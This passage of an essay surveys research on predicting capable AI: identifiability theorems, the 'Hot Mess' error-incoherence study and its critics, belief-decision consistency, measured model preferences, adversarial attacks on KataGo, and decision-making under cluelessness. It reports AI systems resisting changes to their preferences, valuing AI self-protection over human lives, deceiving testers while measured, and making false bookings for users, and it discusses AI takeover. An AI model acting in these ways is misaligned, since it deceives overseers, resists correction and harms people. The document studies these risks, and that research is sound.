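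The models disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, because the observer has never seen those patients with a blood pressure of 1. They make up 60 per cent of all patients. She does know how the treatments work for the other 40 per cent, whose pressure was already 1. Treatment 1 works for all of that 40 per cent, so once the drug sets everyone's pressure to 1, treatment 1 must work for between 40 and 100 per cent of all patients. Treatment 0 works for half of that 40 per cent, so its success rate must be between 20 and 80 per cent. These ranges overlap, so she can't rule out either treatment.

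Theorem 1 generalises this comparison. The observer can rule out a decision if its best possible result, given what she has seen, is worse than the worst possible result of some other decision. If no decision fails this test, she can't rule any out, because there will always be two models that fit the record and lead to different decisions.

Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and that treatment 1 worked for 60 of those 90 and treatment 0 for 40. With the drug, treatment 1 would work for 60 to 70 patients in 100 and treatment 0 for 40 to 50, so the observer could be certain that the AI would choose treatment 1. She can predict better when she has already seen more of the new situation, but a world after a singularity might contain very little that anyone had seen before.

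Bellot and colleagues show that experience of several environments narrows the observer's ranges. Vague information about the new environment doesn't help her. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, no record of its behaviour lets her rule out any decision. More specific information about the new patients may help, but not always enough to rule out a treatment. For example, she may still be unable to exclude either treatment if the share of patients with a pressure of 1 rises from 40 to 90 per cent for unknown reasons.

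Watching the AI also reveals little about whether it believes its decisions are fair. On one definition, a decision is fair to someone if the AI believes the result would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, such as another sex or race. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI could believe this however it behaves. The observer can learn more about whether the AI believes it is doing harm. For example, an AI that gives ordinary patients treatment 1 could believe that this harms anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent of them, compared with treatment 0. In both models in the table, the true figure is 20 per cent, because only type 3 would have done better with treatment 0.

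### When the assumptions fail

Real agents won't meet these assumptions exactly, and relaxing them makes prediction harder. In the original example, the observer could be sure that the AI would rate treatment 1 no more than 0.4 below treatment 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. If she allows for small errors in the AI's model, this limit rises to 0.55. If the AI only approximately chooses the best option, she can rule out a decision only when an alternative is better by a clear margin.

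The most doubtful assumption is that the observer can tell what the AI is trying to achieve, since more than one goal can fit the same record of behavior. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze, then paints the ground red when it gets red paint.

Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can still learn something if she knows how closely the AI's real goal is related to the one she can see. Suppose a patient who has recovered by her standard has at least a 90 per cent chance of having recovered by the AI's. The AI could then rate treatment 1 at most 0.64 below treatment 0. If she knows nothing about the relation, the limit is 1, so she learns nothing from the record.

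Other researchers have found similar limits. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that an agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its world model, because a wrong model can explain the same behaviour. This problem is especially hard to avoid for rare events, which seldom appear in the record. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) considers an observer who even knows the agent's model and planning method. If the agent falls short of the best possible result, she may be unable to tell how much of the shortfall comes from errors in the model and how much from poor planning. This can remain true however many attempts she watches, because the answer can depend entirely on actions that the agent never tries.

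Because Theorem 1 is exact, a superintelligent observer with the same record and assumptions couldn't do better than a human statistician with enough time. The superintelligence might be better at finding other evidence, such as by examining the AI's internal workings or running a small trial with patients who take the extra drug.

### Which limits come from lesser intelligence

A person who can't predict a chess master's next move might be able to if he were a better player. Greater intelligence might also help a forecaster who overlooks an option because she doesn't know the relevant physics, or who can't tell that a baffling plan will work. These failures come from the difference in intelligence, which an observer can sometimes make up for with more time, a computer or advice from another superintelligence that she trusts. At best, Yampolskiy's proof applies to an observer who has none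 of these.

The limits that Turing, Rice and Popper found apply to every observer, and no observer can learn more from a record than Theorem 1 allows. Any observer needs a lot of computation to predict an irreducible process, although a more intelligent one might find a useful coarse description that we had missed or build a faster computer.

Measurement error also limits how far ahead any observer can predict. Suppose a small error in measuring a system's present state doubles every day. Forecasting accurately for ten more days would then require measurements about a thousand times as precise. A more intelligent observer would build better instruments, but would need another thousandfold improvement for each extra ten days. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) combines this limit with the limits on what a consistent system can prove. He argues that no agent that follows an algorithm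 can always verify how far ahead it can predict. A superintelligence might therefore not know its own prediction horizon.

An agent can also make a prediction false by reacting to it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that people or machines who expect an AI to predict their behaviour may adapt to the prediction. Suppose a superintelligence announces whether a child will hold up one finger or two, and the child has decided to do the opposite. The announcement will be wrong, however intelligent the superintelligence is. Turing's imaginary program defeats the checker in the same way. The superintelligence could still write down the correct answer and show it to the child afterwards.

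Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a similar idea to argue that nobody could ever have a reliable test of whether a highly intelligent agent will act safely. They think no agent can know for certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. If the test were simpler than the agent, the agent could run it on itself and know its decision in advance, which they consider impossible.

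This argument is not convincing. People deciding what to have for dinner are already practically certain that they won't choose rat poison, but they still have to think about what they will choose. Likewise, a safety test could predict which decisions an agent will avoid without predicting which one it will make. The test might also be more complicated than the agent, so the agent might be unable to run it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves grant that an outside observer who knew enough about someone's brain could in principle predict whether he would choose pasta or ratatouille, though they expect this to take far more computation than he needs to decide.

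## Whether more capable AI systems become easier or harder to predict

Yampolskiy expected an agent to surprise an observer more as the difference in their intelligence grew. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but researchers can compare AI systems of different ability. Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite results. One found that AI systems make less consistent mistakes on longer tasks, and that larger systems are sometimes less consistent too. The other found that the most capable systems were the easiest to predict.

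### Mistakes that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable systems will fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically, in ways that serve no goal. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias² of 9 and a variance of 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half averages 10, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 9. Both models are always wrong by 3, but you can predict whether the answer will be too high or too low only for the first.

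Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

The researchers tested models on science and general knowledge questions, on fixing bugs in real software, and on safety questions, such as those about a model's own survival. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The research dates from the summer of 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

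The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Models reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

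As the Qwen3 models got larger, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, variance's share stayed level or rose, but the rise was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the correct goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

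The paper also includes a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, famous people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence because it measures people's impressions, and they may have found it harder to see a single purpose in a large company than in an insect.

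Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

If AI systems fail through scattered mistakes rather than by pursuing a consistent wrong goal, forecasters would face a different problem, though not necessarily a harder one. An insurer can't say which houses will burn down next year but can estimate how many will. Someone who knew how often an AI system made serious mistakes could make the same kind of forecast. By contrast, a system with a consistent wrong goal might show no problems for years and then cause the same disaster everywhere.

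### A share is not an amount

The measure is the proportion of a model's error that comes from inconsistency, or variance, so it can rise even when the variance itself falls. Suppose a small model has an error of 40 points, of which 10 (25 per cent) come from variance, and a large model has an error of 4 points, of which 3 (75 per cent) do. The large model's answers still vary much less, and someone who knew the right answers would predict them far better.

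*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, makes this objection and several others. RobertM argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. The post also objects that readers will take "incoherent" in its ordinary sense and conclude that a system with a high incoherence score could not pursue a goal effectively.

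One of the researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The paper now uses "error-incoherence" instead of the earlier version's "incoherence". The researchers also say in their own summary that the relationship between intelligence and this measure is inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence: only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could behave involve steadily pursuing a fixed goal. RobertM replies in a post that the same is true of writing grammatical English, which language models do easily. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they put a lot of effort into training them to complete long tasks.

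*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that errors are less consistent when reasoning is longer, but proposes a different cause. A short chain of plausible reasoning might justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long chain could justify any of them. The effect would then come from the questions rather than from the model answering them. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the hot mess paper's single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

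A defender of the paper replied to RobertM that a system with strong general abilities and the wrong goal should fail consistently, because it would know how to achieve that goal. Inconsistent failures would then be some evidence that a system isn't like this. The argument is reasonable for systems with no reason to hide their goals. But as RobertM pointed out, a system deceiving its testers could look friendly and inconsistent for as long as they were measuring it.

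### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked how well an observer can predict some of a model's answers from its others. They used 500 cases in each of three fields. A model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease, read the transcript of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a certain player was secretly the werewolf, or judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

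Smolin and Wilder asked 16 separate questions about each case. Three asked for a probability in different forms, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Twelve of the decision questions included instructions, written in three equivalent ways. For example, the researchers told the model to act if the probability was above one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet that would gain two points if the patient had the disease and lose one otherwise. In all three versions, acting only when the probability is above one third gives the best average result.

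They then assumed that a single hidden number, z, lay behind all 16 answers. It stands for the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the patient is ill or the player is the werewolf. For each decision, they assumed that

logit P(act) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The number b shows how sharply the model's decisions depend on its belief, and a and b together determine the belief at which it is equally likely to act or not. Suppose this point is one third and the model's belief is one half. If b is 1, the model acts 67 per cent of the time. If b is 10, it acts 99.9 per cent of the time, so its decision is almost certain once you know its belief.

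Smolin and Wilder estimated these numbers on some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. Their main measure was concordance, roughly how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ordering 1. Concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable of their nine models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and much lower for weaker models, such as the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3.

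Predictions for the best models remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder estimated the numbers in two fields and tested them in the third, or left out one of the three kinds of instruction. The weaker models became harder to predict in these tests. They also often acted only at a higher probability when the instruction was phrased as a bet, although the arithmetic was the same. For the best models, asking for a single probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of using all the other answers.

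Smolin and Wilder left out any case in which they couldn't read at least one of the 16 answers. This removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta, and almost none for the GPT-5.6 models. If the unreadable answers came mostly from cases that confused the models, the weaker models may be even less predictable than they appear in the results.

The observer in this study was the same simple formula for every model. It predicted the most capable models best, which should not happen if surprise always grows with the difference in intelligence. The likely reason is that capable models follow instructions better, and the instructions specified when to act, so the task resembled predicting that Deep Blue will try to win. The formula could not predict on its own what a model would believe about a new patient, so that had to be inferred from the model's other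 answers.

### How both results can be true

Hägele and colleagues asked the same question repeatedly and measured how consistent the wrong answers were. Smolin and Wilder asked different questions about the same case and measured how well the answers fitted together, whether or not they were right. A model that always judged healthy patients to be ill would be very predictable by Smolin and Wilder's measure, and Hägele and colleagues would count all its errors as bias.

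The tasks also differed. Smolin and Wilder asked for single decisions about a question with two possible answers, while Hägele and colleagues included software repairs in which a model takes many actions. Small differences can add up over many actions, so a model could be very predictable in one decision and much less so after a hundred.

An experiment by Smolin and Wilder connects the two results. They had a model reason about each case five separate times and asked it for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which gave 25 answers per case. On average, about half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. Answers given after the same reasoning were also generally better predictors of one another than answers given after different reasoning about the same case.

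For example, a model might reason about a patient and settle on a probability of 20 per cent, then start again and settle on 60 per cent. An observer who saw the first attempt could correctly predict every decision that followed from it, such as refusing a test with a threshold of one third, but she would be wrong about the second attempt. The model fits Smolin and Wilder's account within each attempt, but its answers vary between attempts, as Hägele and colleagues found.

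A hospital that watches an AI system reason about a patient is therefore in a better position than one that only studied the system last month. But Smolin and Wilder ran this experiment on only two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and a mid-sized Gemma 3, and neither was among the strongest in their study. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the variation between attempts shrinks or grows as models become more capable.

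### Do preferences become more consistent?

To predict what an agent will do, an observer also needs to know what it wants. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of events from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

The list makes 124,750 possible pairs. If a model's preferences are consistent, an observer can replace all of these with a score for each event, called its utility. Mazeika and colleagues gave each event x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and assumed that the model chooses x over y with probability

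P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if both spreads are 1 and the first event's average is one point higher, the model should choose it 76 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. They were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce such a loop in a quarter of all sets of three events, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

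Larger models also had more similar preferences to one another, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text. This could help forecasters learn about the next model from the current one.

Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were less willing to accept changes to their preferences, but more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. Mazeika and colleagues warn that a model may deny valuing some people's lives above others' when asked directly.

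They checked that the preferences stayed the same after changes such as translating the questions or reordering the options. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made a bigger change. They asked the models to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared those choices with the answers to the bare question that earlier researchers had used.

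Models ranked 50 events in much the same order across different tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings. They preferred saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to owing it. But about 61 per cent of the events changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how much of one event a model would trade for another. For a typical pair of events, the highest rate across the five tasks was about two and a half times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three tasks.

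They suggest that more capable models are more sensitive to context. Their figures for the five models give only partial support to this:

| Model | Average change in rank between tasks | Changes that were statistically significant | Highest exchange rate ÷ lowest, typical pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 places | 12% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 places | 17% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.0 places | 29% | 2.3 |
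| Mistral Small 4 | 2.9 places | 18% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 places | 33% | 3.7 |

Events moved about as many places for the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, as for the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6. But nearly three times as many of Claude's changes were statistically significant, probably because its choices within each task were less random. An observer who knew the task could therefore predict Claude better, but one who ignored it could be more seriously wrong. The exchange rates do support the idea that Claude is more sensitive to context, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

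Even if a model ranks outcomes consistently, the ranking may not predict much of its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers worked out how a model ranked different outcomes, then told it that one of them would follow from its work. Judges who didn't know which outcome the model had been promised found that its work was no better for a high-ranked outcome than for a low-ranked one. People who think they know what an AI system wants therefore can't assume that it will try harder to get it.

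### Players who win and can still be read

An agent can outperform people at rock-paper-scissors and remain predictable. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four language models play 300-round games against 15 simple programs and compared them with 411 people who had played the same programs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won more often than the people against programs with fixed patterns, mainly because they detected the patterns sooner.

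Wang and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves computer programs, to search for short programs that predicted each player's moves. If a player chose at random, no program could be right more than a third of the time on average. AlphaEvolve's programs did substantially better than this for every player. They predicted the models at least as well as a neural network did, and a person could read them.

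The short programs also suggest why the models won. The program that best described people tracked how often an opponent played each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also tracked which move the opponent tended to play after each of the others, and the one for GPT-5.1 used a still larger table. A program designed for people predicted the language models less well than programs designed for those models. Forecasters who imagine what a clever person would do may therefore do worse than those who study the machine's past behavior.

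Opponents can exploit a predictable player, though. Some of the simple programs looked for patterns in their opponents' moves, and people and models generally won less often against these. The best defence against such an opponent is to choose each move at random a third of the time. A player able to do this would be impossible to predict from one round to the next. An agent may therefore become harder to predict as it becomes more capable if others can use their predictions against it.

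### Superhuman Go programs and their blind spots

Programs that play the board game Go are among the closest things we have to a test of a superhuman mind. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated about a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it. Experts couldn't predict the move, but by then many expected AlphaGo to win.

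Later programs were much stronger than AlphaGo was in that match, and people became very confident that they would beat any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it played ordinary Go so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

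The attacking program's main trick was to let KataGo surround a small group of stones, then slowly surround KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo's stones formed a ring, and KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it in 2023 to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

The forecast that KataGo would win was based on an enormous number of games, but almost none contained positions like these. Bellot and colleagues' results suggest the same caution, because an observer can rule out less when a new situation differs more from those she has seen. KataGo's strength elsewhere would also have misled a human spectator, because a person who played that well would have noticed the danger.

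Researchers found a weakness in the Go program KataGo by training another program against it over many games. In positions that exploited the weakness, KataGo then became easier to predict than a human player. An informed spectator could say that it was about to lose while it still rated its position as winning. People can't search for weaknesses this way in an AI system that they meet only once.

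In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to repair the weakness: training KataGo on the kind of position the original attack exploited, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood attackers trained specifically against the improved programs. One of these attackers won 91 per cent of its games.

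KataGo's failures give reason to doubt that greater ability will remove such blind spots, because the program was already superhuman, the rules of Go never change, and its developers knew what kind of mistake to look for. However, the failures don't show that a robust Go program is impossible, and a system that could reason about its own weaknesses might find and repair them itself.

### Proofs that nobody had to foresee

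In mathematics, people can sometimes be sure of a result without trusting the AI system that produces it or predicting how the system will reach it. Proofs written in the programming language Lean are precise enough for a computer to check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle to solve a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem asks when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of all whole numbers up to a, and how far a + b can exceed n in those cases. The proof counts the carries that occur when doubling a number in different bases. Nat Sothanaphan later translated it from Lean into ordinary mathematical prose so that people could follow it.

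Barreto didn't have to predict that the proof would count carried digits. He needed a precise statement of the problem so that Lean could check whether the systems had solved it. This put him in a much stronger position than a spectator who expects Kasparov to win because of his record, since Lean can check a proof regardless of its author's record.

A check of this kind also makes inconsistency fairly harmless. If a system produces a hundred different attempts and 99 are wrong, the mathematician can keep the one that passes. Hägele and colleagues found a related benefit from averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averages of 32 answers had about a thirty-second of the variance of single ones. But they point out that a system acting in the world can rarely combine attempts this way, because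 it often can't undo one action before trying another.

Lean can check a proof, but nobody could have used it in 2025 to predict whether an AI system would solve this problem the following January. It also checks only the statement people give it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that Erdős had misstated the problem, and that others had worked out what he probably meant only a few months before the solution. A correct proof of the original wording would have been of little interest.

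Stating precisely what we want is far harder outside mathematics. An engineer might be able to specify the load a bridge must carry and prove that a design can carry it under an accepted model of the materials, but nobody can write down in a proof language like Lean what would make a city a good place to live. Even if a superintelligence proved that a plan met every requirement people knew how to state, they could still be unable to foresee effects they hadn't thought to mention.

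### Minds beyond all of these systems

Vinge's claim was about an agent far more capable than its observer. In the studies of language models, the researchers understood all the tasks. Smolin and Wilder knew what a sensible response to a bet would be, and Hägele and colleagues could calculate bias only because they had a target, such as the right answer to a science question. If a mind far surpassed people in every field, they would have no answer key for its hardest decisions and might be unable to tell a mistake from a plan they didn't understand.

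Trends among existing models are also a poor basis for predicting such a mind. These models learned from vast amounts of human writing, which may be one reason their preferences and beliefs are familiar to us. If a later system learned mainly from its own experience, its behaviour might become more consistent but less familiar.

The superhuman systems, however, are narrow. KataGo can't bribe its opponent or change the rules, and Aristotle can't make Lean accept an invalid proof. KataGo's wins are easy to predict partly because it can do so little else, and an agent that surpassed people in every field would not be limited in this way.

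The tests also leave out how others would respond. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* imagines a Friday evening in 2027 when competing AI systems make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and other systems raise prices because demand seems high. Hundreds of people can't get dinner, although some tables are empty. An observer who accurately predicted each system's choices in a test where the others didn't react might still not have foreseen this outcome.

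## How to act when the possibilities cannot be listed

People who can't foresee what a superhuman mind would do may still have to decide whether to build one, how quickly, and with what goals. Bostrom objected that Unpredictability would leave them no reason to try to make the singularity turn out well. People have a reason to steer an event only if they expect some of their choices to turn out better than others. They can't expect that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, however much they study.

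People who want to prevent the singularity face the same problem. If its outcome were completely unknowable, they could prefer the present world because they know it, but they couldn't say that the next one would be worse. Vinge himself worried that amplifying a few people's intelligence would create a sinister elite, a worry that is inconsistent with taking "completely unknowable" literally.

Acting as if Unpredictability were false works only if we know which efforts would help. The argument for acting this way is that our efforts might help if Unpredictability is false, and that we lose nothing we could have foreseen if it is true.

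Sandberg and Hanson had a different complaint, that the word "unknowable" stops people from thinking. Sandberg compared using it to ending a discussion with "It is the Will of God", and thought it also made people feel helpless. Hanson wrote that some of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them. Unpredictability could still be true, since their complaint is about how people behave, but believers who stop looking won't find any evidence against it.

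### Knowing less, and not knowing which way

Bostrom's objection does not seem to apply to Vinge's milder claim, that a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable". Suppose an engineer who understood the new minds well would expect a safety measure to raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 60 per cent. Someone who understands them poorly might expect a rise of only one percentage point. If eight billion lives depend on the outcome, that rise would still save 80 million lives on average, so that person has a strong reason to support the measure.

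But she might instead think that the measure could do anything from lowering the chance by five points to raising it by ten, and have no idea how to weigh these possibilities. She may know a great deal about how the measure works and still have no reason to support it. Bostrom's objection then applies to her too, although she never claimed that the future was unknowable.

Philosophers call this cluelessness, and it arises in ordinary life too. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Almost anything we do affects who is born later, and those people affect who is born after them, so we cannot foresee most of the consequences of our acts. Lenman concluded that a moral theory that judges acts by all their consequences can hardly tell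 us what to do.

Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many of these cases are harmless. If you help someone across a road and delay a driver, you may change which child he later conceives. The child might become a tyrant or a great doctor, but you have no more reason to expect one than the other, so you can ignore both. Greaves thought cases were much harder when we have definite reasons on both sides. For example, mosquito nets save children from malaria, and the children's survival may affect population size for generations. There are serious arguments that this would be good and that it would be bad, and it's unclear how to weigh them.

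Most decisions about a singularity are like the decision about mosquito nets. Warning the public about dangerous AI may make companies more careful, or it may persuade an ambitious listener to start another AI company.

### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Greaves's hard cases involve arguments that we know about. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) also considers possibilities that we have never thought of. Impartial altruists want things to go as well as possible for everyone, wherever and whenever they live.

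DiGiovanni calls all the possibilities that nobody has listed the "catch-all". An altruist's own list is not a random sample of everything that could happen, because it depends on what she finds interesting, whom she talks to, and whether she would like to act. Suppose she campaigns for the welfare of AI systems, then realises that public sympathy might help hostile AIs to take over. To decide whether she should now expect more bad possibilities in the catch-all, she would have to know how likely she was to think of this danger if the catch-all were mostly good, and if it were mostly bad.

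The possibilities on her list are also too vague. "A superintelligence with the wrong goals takes over" might mean that it turns everything into paperclips or leaves people 1 per cent of the reachable universe. DiGiovanni supposes that giving these two outcomes weights of 80 and 20 per cent is no more reasonable than giving them 20 and 80. If the paperclip world is worth 0 and the other 10, a takeover is worth 2 with the first weights and 8 with the second.

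DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduced the argument to three premises, which come to roughly this:

1. An impartial altruist is justified in preferring one act to another only if she has grounds to expect that an ideal version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would prefer it too.
2. If she understands the consequences too coarsely, she has no such grounds, and she can't compare the acts.
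3. Everyone understands the total consequences of every act too coarsely.

Therefore nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds.

DiGiovanni points out that people can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion. But those reasons may not be enough. According to *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, one judge of a contest for critics of the argument thought any plausible moral view must count consequences to some extent, since we should save two drowning children rather than one, all else equal. Anyone who holds such a view has to explain why the children's remote descendants don't count too.

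### Choosing with a range of probabilities

DiGiovanni represents an altruist's beliefs with imprecise credences. He holds that one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every admissible probability, meaning every probability that fits the evidence. An option's expected value is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Under a related rule that philosophers call maximality, a person should reject any option that is worse than the same alternative on every admissible probability, and may choose any of the rest.

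For example, suppose a government has to decide whether to license the first general assembler. Licensing it will bring a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it isn't, and the evidence is consistent with any chance of safety from 30 to 70 per cent. The government could license it now, ban it now, or ban it after a pointless inquiry that costs 5. It could also pay 10 for a test that will show whether the assembler is safe, and license it only if it passes.

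| Chance that the assembler is safe | License now | Ban | Pointless inquiry, then ban | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −40 | 0 | −5 | 20 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −5 | 40 |
| 70% | 40 | 0 | −5 | 60 |

The inquiry is worse than a simple ban in every row, so the government should reject it. The rule doesn't rank licensing now against a ban, because licensing is better in one row and worse in another. The two aren't tied, because even a small gift would break a tie. If the makers offered a gift worth 1 in exchange for a licence, licensing would be worth between −39 and 41, and the rule still wouldn't rank the two.

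Testing is better than every other option in every row. Its range, from 20 to 60, overlaps with the range for licensing now, but the two can still be compared because the government has to compare them at the same probability, and testing is better at each one.

Unawareness can change this result. A terrorist might get the design because of the test, or engineers might learn something from it that makes later machines safer. If the government thinks that side effects it hasn't listed could be worth anything from −80 to 30, testing could be anywhere from 60 worse than a ban to 90 better, so the rule no longer favours testing.

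DiGiovanni believes that this happens whenever we try to improve the distant future. His example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. He guesses that one person's work on it could lower the chance that such systems take over by as much as two percentage points, or raise it by as much as one, since safety measures might make companies complacent. He admits that he made up the numbers, and says that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for a narrower range. The example shows what his rule implies if the ranges are this wide, but it isn't evidence that they are.

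### Making a best guess anyway

The usual alternative is to pick a single probability for everything and maximise expected value. A government that settled on a 50 per cent chance of safety would rate licensing and banning equally, so it would decide based on the makers' gift. Supporters point out that we have to choose something anyway. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason for what we choose.

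They also argue that people who find options incomparable can end up worse off with nothing in return. Suppose a woman can't compare a house with a boat. She swaps the house for the boat, then swaps the boat for the same house with a broken window, which she can't compare with the boat either. DiGiovanni replies that they are assuming her choices should not depend on options she has already passed up, an assumption he finds less plausible than his first premise. If she remembers that she once had the house intact, she can refuse the second swap. But then two people offered the same swap might reasonably respond differently because of what they used to own.

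A stronger objection is that the argument would make ordinary life impossible, since nobody can list everything that might happen after eating a sandwich. DiGiovanni replies that we should suspend judgment only when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Every sensible way of filling them in implies that the sandwich is safe to eat. We understand how eating affects us and have a long record of doing it safely, but we have no such understanding or record for the impartial good.

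This is a good defence for small choices, such as which sandwich to eat, but many decisions fall between those and decisions about the fate of the universe. Skilled forecasters do better than chance on questions about wars and elections without a complete list of what might happen. DiGiovanni needs his third premise to hold for every pair of acts, and it is much more plausible for a choice between two research grants than for a choice between helping a stranger and starting a nuclear war.

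Others suggest that unlisted effects cancel out on average because we don't know whether they will be mostly good or mostly bad. DiGiovanni objects that they stop cancelling out as soon as we think of a new possibility. But an estimate can be reasonable now even if we will revise it later, just as a rain forecast can. His objection is stronger against people who have already found reasons on both sides, because those reasons may not be equally strong.

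### Between a verdict and no verdict

Critics have also attacked the rule for ranges. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place in the contest, which drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*), objected that under maximality a single admissible probability can block a verdict that all the others support. If an act would at worst lead to one death and at best save a million lives, the rule does not rank it above or below doing nothing.

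Vinding proposed that one act can be better than another to a degree. If an act's expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from a low figure below zero to a high figure above it, then

degree = (high + low) / (high − low)

The degree runs from −1 to 1. It is almost exactly 1 for the act that might save a million lives, 0 for licensing the assembler now, and 0.025 for licensing it with the gift, so small advantages have a small effect.

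One judge replied that the ends of our ranges are hopelessly vague. If nobody can say whether the act would at worst kill one person or a million, its degree could be anything from 0 to nearly 1. Vinding's general formula for comparing two acts also has the odd feature that adding the same unrelated event to both can reverse their ranking. His criticism of the veto is convincing, but his measure helps only people who can say roughly how wide their uncertainty is.

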